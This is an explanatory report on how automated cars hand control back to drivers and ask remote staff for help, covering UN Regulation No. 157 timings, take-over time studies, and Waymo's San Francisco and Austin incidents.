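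Wang and colleagues tested scent, a less familiar channel. Eighteen people sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving before a beep signalled them to take over. In some trials, an experimenter also released a peppermint scent when cued, either at the beep or three seconds before it. Technical interruptions left 33 usable trials of the 54 planned. People reported noticing the scent in 8 of 13 trials when the cue came with the beep, but in only 2 of 8 when it came earlier. The study didn't measure when the scent reached the driver, and each arrangement used a different driving scenario, so it can't show whether scent helps. The design does allow for scent's main limit, its slowness, by using the beep for the actual request in every trial.

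### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires, second by second

International rules set much of this design for some Level 3 cars. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the amended text, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to the regulation. It calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

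The rules for when the car must ask depend on whether the event was known in advance. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, it must ask as soon as it detects the event. It must also ask at once if it detects a fault that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

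| Time since the request began | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal appears, with a sound, a vibration or both. It includes a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Films, games and other non-driving activities on the car's own displays stop. |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The signals escalate and stay escalated. They must now include vibration or another signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. |
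| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights, changes the signal to show greater urgency and slows to a stop. |
| After stopping | The system switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car cannot move off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until the next engine start. |

The car keeps driving for the first ten seconds. It may slow down but should not normally stop. During the minimum risk manoeuvre, it is designed to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop where the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder if the system can change lanes; otherwise, it is the car's own lane. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

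These figures determine how far ahead the car has to ask about a planned event. At 130 km/h (36 metres per second), it covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s² takes about another 160 metres. If the car does not slow down before the manoeuvre, it has to ask at least 520 metres before the exit.

Unplanned events offer no such margin. A system approved for 130 km/h has to detect what is ahead at a distance of at least 150 metres, which the car covers in just over four seconds. If it first detects a stationary obstacle at that distance, it has to brake by itself while asking for help, because it can't wait ten seconds for the driver. The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car waits for the driver to take over, and a hazard may be closer than that.

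The driver's behaviour can also trigger a takeover request. The car must issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also check for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it cannot confirm at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a separate warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car makes a takeover request.

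Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. Once the request ends, the system is not allowed to switch to another feature that keeps steering or controlling speed. This prevents one kind of mode confusion, in which a driver takes over from Level 3 and is unknowingly left in Level 2.

Other details could still surprise a driver. In many cars, touching the brake switches off cruise control. Under this regulation, braking firmly without holding the wheel overrides the car's speed control, but the steering stays on and the car makes a takeover request. Using the indicator also triggers a request, which may puzzle a driver who only wanted the car to change lanes.

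The regulation requires the car to show the driver what to do, but text explaining why is optional. The car's data recorder must store a reason for each request, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver, so the car could display at least this broad category. The rule about stopping films and games applies only to the car's own displays, so it doesn't cover a phone in the driver's hand.

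### The rules that follow in 2026 and 2027

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of it on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

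The new rules cover both cars that need a person as a fallback and cars that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a company's summary of the framework, a car that needs a fallback person must verify that the person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describe an approach that relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests and instead requires manufacturers to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and to monitor their cars in use.

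A proposal for the accompanying guidance resembles Norman's call for continual feedback. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the car would continuously present the information a user needs to take over, for example through ambient lighting, indicator symbols or changes in dashboard colour. A driver who glanced up before any request would then have some idea of the car's state. But Norman's control-wheel case showed that people can overlook a display that is always there.

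China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, and it too requires a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. The Level 3 car that Volkswagen is testing in Hefei would have to meet the standard if it comes up for approval after the July 2027 start date.

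### The cost of needless requests

Even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose a car needs its driver's help in one minute out of every 1,000. Its software requests help in 99% of those minutes and in 0.5% of the others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, it makes 99 necessary requests and about 500 needless ones, so about five out of six requests are false alarms.

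Drivers who learn this pattern have a reason to respond slowly. Walch, Colley and Weber (2019) warn in *Driving-Task-Related Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Driving* that a system that often falls back on its driver may lose the driver's trust. In a Level 3 car, a driver who ignores what seems to be another false alarm can end up stopped in a motorway lane with the hazard lights on.

The United Nations rule limits how far a carmaker can raise the threshold for asking the driver to take over, because the car must ask as soon as it detects an unplanned event or a relevant fault. The carmaker can still make the car detect problems more accurately or handle more of them alone. It could also have the car ask the driver for help that doesn't involve taking control.

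### Asking for a decision instead of control

Walch and colleagues distinguish three ways for a driver and an automated car to work together. In a control shift, such as a takeover, the car changes mode and the driver does some or all of the driving. In shared control, the driver and the automation both control the car continuously, for example through a steering wheel that lets each sense the other's input. In cooperation, the driver helps in a short, self-contained exchange while the car keeps driving in the same mode.

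Suppose an automated car is stuck behind a slow truck on a country road, and the truck blocks its sensors. The car could ask the driver to take control and overtake. Or it could cooperate with the driver by asking whether to overtake and then carrying out the manoeuvre itself.

The argument for cooperation is that it avoids the problems of takeovers. Walch and colleagues cite research in which drivers responded late or incorrectly even when they had enough time, and steered unsteadily after a period of automation. A driver who only makes a decision doesn't have to steer or understand a change of mode, and the car behind the truck can wait as long as the driver likes for an answer. Their paper is a conceptual overview with no experimental results of its own, so it explains why cooperation might work better but doesn't measure how much better.

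Cooperation also works in fewer situations than a takeover, because the car has to be able to carry out whatever the driver decides. A decision doesn't help when a camera fails or the car can no longer find its lane. The driver also still needs situation awareness. Someone who has been reading may approve an unsafe overtaking manoeuvre without checking properly, and the car would then carry it out.

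The wording of the question matters as much here as it did for the table legs. "Overtake?" could be a question about what the driver wants or whether the road is clear. A driver in a hurry might answer yes to the first while the car treats the answer as a yes to the second. If the car instead asks "Is the oncoming lane clear?", the driver knows where to look and which fact the car's sensors cannot supply.

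## How long a driver needs to take over

When a car asks its driver to take over, the driver has to stop what they are doing, work out what is happening and start driving before the car reaches something it can't handle. This is more demanding than telling the car that the oncoming lane is clear, which the driver can do while leaving the driving to the car.

### From the signal to steady driving

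A driver who is reading on a phone when the takeover request sounds has to notice the sound, look up, put the phone down, and move their hands and feet back to the controls. They also have to understand the scene, choose between braking and steering, act, and then steady the car. These steps overlap, and the driver's hands can reach the wheel before the driver knows why they need to take over.

Take-over time ends at the driver's first deliberate input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) report that researchers usually count this as the moment when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its travel. They chose this endpoint over the return of the hands to the wheel because the time drivers take to return their hands varies little between situations, and the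 movement may be mostly reflex.

A driver can make a quick first input and still take over badly, so take-over time alone can't show whether a takeover was safe. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) describes a simulator run in which a driver had 8 seconds' warning of roadworks and braked after about one second. The driver then moved right to avoid the roadworks and hit a car coming up from behind, 9.4 seconds after taking control.

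The period after the first input can last much longer than the take-over time. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) timed 38 drivers in a simulator from their first input until they had dealt with the hazard by stopping, changing lanes or passing it. This took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian had walked into the road and 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked a lane. Even then, the driver's steering and speed may not have been back to normal.

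### What 129 experiments found

The usual baseline for take-over time is a meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. It covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which produced 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

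The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, so that only one thing changed at a time.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
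| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only* | −1.41 s |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer experiments each.

Using a handheld device adds over a second to the time a driver needs to take over, while a hands-free visual task adds about a third of a second. The phone is therefore a larger problem than the car's own screen, but the United Nations rule on films and games doesn't cover it.

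Across the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis, adding mental load with demanding memory tasks did not significantly change the mean takeover time, and age had no consistent effect. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation on the quiet road raised the time only to 2.76 seconds.

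Fatigue may harm the quality of a takeover more than the speed of the takeover suggests. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an experiment in which drivers had five seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder, followed worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, which makes all these figures harder to use. In one experiment in the review, mean take-over times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds with time budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Take-over time therefore depends on both how soon drivers can act and how soon they think they need to. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

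### Why the mean is a poor design target

If a carmaker allowed only the mean of 2.72 seconds, many drivers would not have time to touch the controls, let alone avoid a hazard. Adding a few seconds helps, but the carmaker still has to know how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers in the meta-analysis could have been much slower than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

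Most take-over times are short, but a few are much longer. Suppose they have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, close to some of the experiments in the review. If they follow a log-normal distribution, which is often used for data of this shape, half of the drivers take over within 2.7 seconds, about 9% need more than 5 seconds, and about 2% need more than 7. A designer who assumed a symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would expect only 0.4% to need more than 7 seconds, about a fifth as many.

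The spread also grows with the mean. Across the experiments in the meta-analysis, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. Holding a phone therefore probably makes very slow responses more common, as well as adding 1.3 seconds to the average. The range is wider still when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment without time pressure in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

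### Seven seconds at 100 km/h

Many experiments use a time budget of 7 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres per second, so the request comes about 194 metres before the obstacle. The table shows how much of that distance remains if the car keeps its speed until the driver acts and the driver then brakes to a stop.

| Driver acts after | Distance covered | Distance left | Braking needed |
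|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 28 m | 167 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 2.7 s | 75 m | 119 m | 3.2 m/s² |
| 5 s | 139 m | 56 m | 6.9 m/s² |
| 6 s | 167 m | 28 m | 13.9 m/s² |

An average driver can stop with moderate braking. A driver who needs 5 seconds to take over has to brake very hard, and one who needs 6 can't stop an ordinary car in time. The slower drivers might still steer round the obstacle if the next lane is free, but they have the least time to check that lane.

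In a 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, 57 people aged 18 to 72 sat in a simulator at Delft University of Technology while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. When the car was 7 seconds away from a crash site blocking its lane, it beeped three times and displayed "Please Take Over!" on the windscreen. The driver had to move into the left lane, pass the crash site and move back.

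Each person did this nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of a memory task. In the task, a blue box changed position on a screen, and participants pressed a button when its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier (0, 1 or 2, with higher numbers being harder).

Nobody crashed, but denser traffic made all six of the study's measures worse. Drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and had a shorter minimum time to collision. They also felt less satisfied, more at risk and more pressed for time. The memory task also shortened the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less satisfied and more at risk, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

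The researchers then looked at the takeover buffer, which is the part of the time budget left after the driver's first input:

takeover buffer = time budget − take-over time.

Drivers with buffers of 5 to 6 seconds had the best results. But every driver had the same 7 seconds of warning, so a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds means that the driver acted within 1 or 2 seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they were alert or skilled. The experiment can't show that a slow driver would do equally well with a longer warning. It also can't show whether the benefit levels off beyond 6 seconds, because almost nobody could have had a longer buffer.

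After each takeover, participants said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than 7 seconds. The researchers used these answers to derive an adaptive time budget. The car predicts the driver's take-over time and adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. At 100 km/h, a driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, or 232 metres, and one with a predicted time of 5 seconds would get 10.3 seconds, or 286 metres.

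The rule has an odd drop in the middle. A driver with a predicted take-over time of 3 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds gets only 8.4. A smooth formula would avoid this, and a straight line would roughly fit the researchers' data on how preferred budgets rose with take-over time.

The adaptive time budgets were closer to participants' stated preferences than a fixed 7 seconds was, with an average error 13% smaller. This is a weak test because the rule came from the same people's preferences and no one drove with it. Liang and colleagues also limit the idea to non-urgent situations, which excludes hazards such as a car suddenly cutting in.

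Their review argues that too long a budget is also harmful, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The review's curve shows outcomes improving and then slowly declining as the budget grows, but it is a sketch of the expected relationship, without numbers. Recommendations from the experiments it covers range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because researchers define a good takeover differently. Older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers 10 seconds, which is also the minimum wait under the United Nations rule.

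### Estimating whether the driver is ready

An adaptive budget depends on predicting take-over time before the request. A camera facing the driver can track the eyes and head to estimate how long the driver has been looking away from the road. Sensors in the wheel and pedals, along with cameras, can show whether the driver's hands and feet are near the controls. Wearable sensors can record heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common measure of arousal. A program trained on earlier takeovers then uses these signals to predict take-over time or rate the driver's readiness.

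The car can also use data on traffic and road conditions. In their review, Liang and colleagues rate these, along with steering and pedal sensors, as widely validated predictors. They rate wearable sensors as still emerging, because movement and other noise disturb the signals. Their rating of cameras is less clear, since they describe gaze as consistently validated in the text but as emerging in a table.

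Azimi and colleagues' experiment offers evidence on whether the situation or signals from the driver's body are the better guide. Each of the 38 drivers faced both the pedestrian and the crashed car under three conditions: with no other task, during a conversation, and during a spoken memory task. The researchers recorded skin conductance, heart rate variability and blood oxygen changes in the front of the brain.

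The type of hazard made a large difference to how people drove. Drivers took about 6.5 seconds longer to deal with the pedestrian, and their speed and braking varied more. The extra tasks had no significant effect on how long drivers took, and only small effects on their braking and speed control.

Skin conductance usually rises with mental effort, but in these drivers it spiked less often during the memory task than when they had nothing else to do. They also rated the takeover as less demanding after the memory task. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to happen is itself tiring or stressful, or that participants set the task aside to watch the road. Either way, inferring low mental load from low arousal would have given the wrong result for these drivers.

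These results favour context but are not conclusive. Azimi and colleagues compared average signals between conditions and did not report whether a driver's signals predicted how well that driver took over. Drivers also consistently met the pedestrian before the crashed car, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The two hazards required different manoeuvres, which probably explains part of the difference in duration. In the Delft experiment, where every takeover required the same lane change, neither traffic nor the memory task significantly changed how long drivers took to complete it after their first input.

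Starting with context is still practical because the car already has sensors pointed at the road. Azimi and colleagues suggest earlier or more urgent requests for moving hazards such as pedestrians, but that works only if the car detects them early enough.

### Predicting a bad takeover while it happens

Sun and colleagues took a different approach, starting their predictions once the driver had taken control. Their model rests on bounded rationality, the idea that people decide as well as they can with limited information, time and attention. They built a simulated driver with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, and then gave it three human limits:

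- It misjudges the distance to other cars, with larger errors further away.
- It reacts strongly to objects that grow quickly in its view, a response known as looming aversion.
- Its actions take effect after a delay of up to 2 seconds.

Four numbers control these limits, including two for the errors in distance. The values that describe the real driver are unknown, so the software starts with 20 different sets. It simulates what a driver with each set would have done over the last half-second, compares the result with what the real driver did, and gives more weight to the sets that match. This method is called a particle filter. The software uses the weighted average to simulate the next 3 seconds and warns if the simulation ends in a collision. It repeats the process as the takeover continues, so the estimate can change if the driver becomes more hesitant.

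The researchers put 41 people with an average age of 23 in a real car cockpit surrounded by projected traffic. Each took control 32 times while approaching roadworks at 100 km/h, with 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' warning. Before each takeover, they watched the road, watched a video, played a phone game or read a book. The researchers then tested the model on 200 of the takeovers that ended in a collision.

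| Method | Warned at least 0.5 s ahead | At least 1 s ahead | At least 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with human limits, updated during the takeover | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Same kind of model without human limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

In the run where the driver braked after one second, the model with human limits predicted the collision 2.6 seconds ahead. That could be enough time for the car to brake or to stop the driver from changing lanes.

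However, the test included only takeovers that ended in collisions, so a program that warned every time would have scored 100%. The results don't measure how often the model would warn a driver who was taking over safely.

Sun and colleagues also checked the estimated limits against eye tracking. When the model inferred that a driver was judging distances poorly, the driver's gaze was usually abnormal at some point during that period. But the researchers counted any overlap as a match, and their thresholds for gaze spread classed about a third of all moments as abnormal, so many matches could have occurred by chance. The model made no corresponding inference during about half of the periods of abnormal gaze.

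### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis used a real car. Take-over times did not differ significantly between simpler and more realistic simulators, but the researchers grouped the real cars with moving-platform simulators, so this comparison can't show that take-over times in simulators match those on the road.

Participants in a simulator know that something is going to happen. In the Delft experiment, the request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study took control 32 times in about two hours, while a driver on a real motorway might go weeks without a request. The meta-analysis found that people were a second faster the second time and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. A first takeover on a real road could therefore be slower than the laboratory averages.

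Sessions are also too short to reproduce months of uneventful driving, during which people may come to rely on the car. Some drivers who are watching the road still crash because they expect the car to act, and a test of how fast people respond to a beep would not detect that problem.

Drivers in a simulator are in no danger, so they may respond more slowly or take risks they would avoid on a road. The 200 collisions that Sun and colleagues sampled were about 57% of the total, which implies some 350 collisions in 1,312 takeovers, or more than a quarter. The Delft experiment had none. The shorter warnings and different traffic probably explain much of the difference, but it's hard to know how many of the participants who crashed would have pulled out in front of a real car.

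Data from real cars suggest faster responses. The review cites 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Many of these drivers were probably test staff who were already watching the road, in which case their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

Wang and Zhou assembled a much larger set of recordings from ordinary roads, covering 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, most of them in North America. The cars had Level 2 assistance, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road. Many took over without any request, which leaves no starting point for measuring take-over time. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system switched off.

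The recordings are more useful for studying what happens after the switch to manual control. The researchers selected 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch. So even drivers who chose when to take over often had less margin just after taking control than just before. The takeover didn't necessarily cause this, because a gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect, but the smaller margin is a reason for the car to keep its collision protection active during the change.

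## How driverless cars ask remote staff, and what happens to the answers

When a driverless taxi's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a person in an office, sometimes on another continent. Unlike a driver who tells the car that the oncoming lane is clear, this person can't see the road directly. Most of the public evidence on this kind of remote assistance concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

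### One request, from question to reply

Waymo's *Fleet response* gives the example of a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car's software detects the cones but can't tell which lane they close, so it asks a remote agent. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and look at a 3D picture of what the software has detected around the car.

Rewinding helps because the agent joins partway through the scene. The video from ten seconds earlier might show a worker dragging a cone aside. The 3D picture displays part of the machine's model, which the agent can compare with the video. If a cone appears in the video but not in the picture, the software has missed it.

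The agent can reply by marking a lane as closed or asking the car to use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a path. In Waymo's example, a car on a narrow street has to make way for a truck. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, but the agent's guidance let the car use one to clear the street.

While the car waits for a reply, its software keeps working on the problem, since the scene may change. If a van parked across the open lane drives off, the car can carry on without an answer. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of these situations without assistance. When a reply does arrive, the software evaluates it and can reject it. Even after a reply, the car may stop if the software determines that stopping is safest. If it can't start again by itself, a roadside crew may have to retrieve it.

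This is a company's description of how the exchange should go. It gives no figures for how often agents are wrong or how often cars reject their advice.

### Seventy agents and a growing fleet

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The fleet has since grown by half. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that recall documents from November cover all 4,488 vehicles. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover 64 cars. Waymo would need about 105 agents to restore the February ratio.

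Such ratios are possible because agents see a car only when it sends a request. A specialised US team also coordinates with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions.

Waymo hasn't published how often its cars ask remote staff for help, but its staffing gives a rough upper limit. In February the cars drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides each week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or one hour for every 340 miles and every 34 rides. If each request took one minute (an assumed figure) and agents never paused, the cars could ask at most about once every six miles, or a little under twice per ride. The true rate could be far lower, because some agents must be free to answer new requests within seconds.

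Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. The camera images have to reach the agent and the reply has to come back, so the network adds 300 or 500 milliseconds to an exchange. At 35 mph, a car travels 4.7 or 7.8 metres in that time.

The agent takes longer to answer than the network takes to carry the messages. Waymo said in a letter, described in Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), that advice arrives on average within seconds of a request. In five seconds, the same car would cover 78 metres. Moving an agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save a fifth of a second, which matters little when the car is standing still. It would matter much more if the agent were steering, because each correction would be based on an out-of-date picture.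 But half of all messages take longer than the median delay, which doesn't show how slow the slowest connections are.

### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but the cars sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the power cut caused a spike in these requests. The requests backed up, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

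Photographs showed Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, some blocking other Waymo cars. The company paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But with hundreds of cars facing dark traffic signals at once, requests queued up and each car had to wait longer for an answer.

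**A queue calculation with invented figures.** Suppose ten agents take 30 seconds over each request, so that together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, the cars send an average of 12 a minute. If the cars run into trouble independently of one another, the number in any one minute will usually be between 5 and 19, and the agents keep up. Then the power fails and the cars send 30 requests a minute. The backlog after *t* minutes is

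(requests per minute − answers per minute) × *t* = (30 − 20) × *t*.

| Minutes since the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 15 | 150 | 7.5 minutes |

If the surge ends after 15 minutes and requests fall back to 12 a minute, the agents reduce the backlog by 8 a minute and need another 19 minutes to clear it. If the cars had sent half as many requests during the power cut, or 15 a minute, the agents could have kept up.

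In a real queue, a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't usually send new questions, which slows the queue's growth. But a stopped car can block others that then need help too, and an agent needs more time to understand a jammed junction.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This reduces the agents' workload, but it also removes a check that may have been useful at some junctions. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of San Francisco's junctions that day, and a car would be wrong to treat those as ordinary four-way stops.

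Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have taken down wireless communications, or the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed. He also suspected poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, a weakness he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Waymo's explanation, published three days after the power cut, supports the idea of an overloaded queue but doesn't exclude the other causes.

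The order in which agents answer requests can matter as much as how many they answer. Suppose one car is blocking two others and all three have asked for help. If the agents answer the two at the back first, none of the cars can move. Smith therefore argued that treating each car as independent may make such jams hard to clear.

Smith also questioned whether a car that stops in traffic to wait for an answer meets the definition of Level 4. In his view, a car meets it if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably the better description. SAE International's standard accepts some stops in a lane as minimal risk conditions, and Smith has pushed for years to add a minimum requirement. His objection is strong in this case because a Level 4 car shouldn't need anyone to respond, yet traffic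 in San Francisco depended on somebody responding quickly.

### Austin: a wrong answer to a stopped car

The second failure involved one car and one question. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the failure partly from video evidence.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes each way with no divider. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction in the left lane was the first vehicle to stop.

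Three cars then overtook the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent a request to remote assistance with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, heading east in the lane beside the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

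The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No", but the question left room for error. It covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean that the vehicle was some other kind of bus, that the signals were off, or that the agent was looking at the wrong vehicle. "Active signals" is also vague, since a school bus has indicators as well as red lights and stop arms.

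The wording also leaves out the consequence of the answer. It resembles a request to label a picture, but the reply let a stopped car drive past children boarding a bus. A clearer message might read "Stopped for a school bus. Are its stop arms folded away?", with the choices "Yes", "No", "Can't tell" and "Not a school bus". The car would stay stopped after a "No" or a "Can't tell". A hurried agent could still press the wrong button, but the message would make the stakes clear.

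Drivers who illegally passed the bus may have misled the agent in two ways, though both are guesses. The agent could have seen several cars pass, either live or by rewinding the video, and concluded that the road was open, as it usually is when cars stream past a bus. The cars may also have briefly hidden the stop arms.

Waymo had recently fixed another fault with the same result. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then moved off too soon. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour, some wrongly inferred that they were in the bus's way. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations linked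 to this fault. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin incident.

That update stopped the cars from putting the bus's progress ahead of its stop signals. It couldn't help a car that had accepted a remote agent's answer that no signals were active. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that most of the school-bus incidents known to NHTSA occurred after Waymo had completed the update. The regulator is now examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The number that involved a remote agent is not public. The NTSB's account of the Austin case, released on 3 March 2026, is preliminary and does not determine the probable cause.

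### Checking an answer against the sensors

Waymo's car in Austin had already stopped for the bus, so its software presumably had some evidence that it should. The agent's one-word reply then outweighed that evidence. Waymo hasn't published what the software detected or how it weighed the reply.

A system can combine the two with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose agents answer this question wrongly 2% of the time, whichever answer is right. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on (0.98 ÷ 0.02), so it divides the odds that they are on by 49. The probabilities below are invented.

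| Car's estimate that the signals are on, before the reply | Estimate after the agent answers "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 28% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the car's sensors had given a 95% probability that the signals were on, there would still be more than a one-in-four chance that they were on after a very reliable agent answered "No". A car that simply follows the answer discards the information in the first column.

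The two possible errors are also very unequal. Staying behind a bus that has finished loading wastes some time, while passing one that is still loading could kill a child. If the second error is 1,000 times as bad as the first, the car should move only when the probability that the signals are on is below about 0.1%. No row in the table is close to that. One "No" should let the car move only if it had already estimated that probability at below about 5%. Above that, the answer can't justify moving, so the car should keep waiting and looking, and has no reason to ask an agent.

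The calculation assumes that the agent and the software make mistakes independently, but they may not, because both depend on the same cameras. Low sun that hides the flashing lights from the software could also hide them from the agent. A second agent looking at the same pictures would add less evidence than the calculation suggests, and would lengthen the queue. A few more seconds of video may help more, since a stop arm that stays out is hard to mistake for long.

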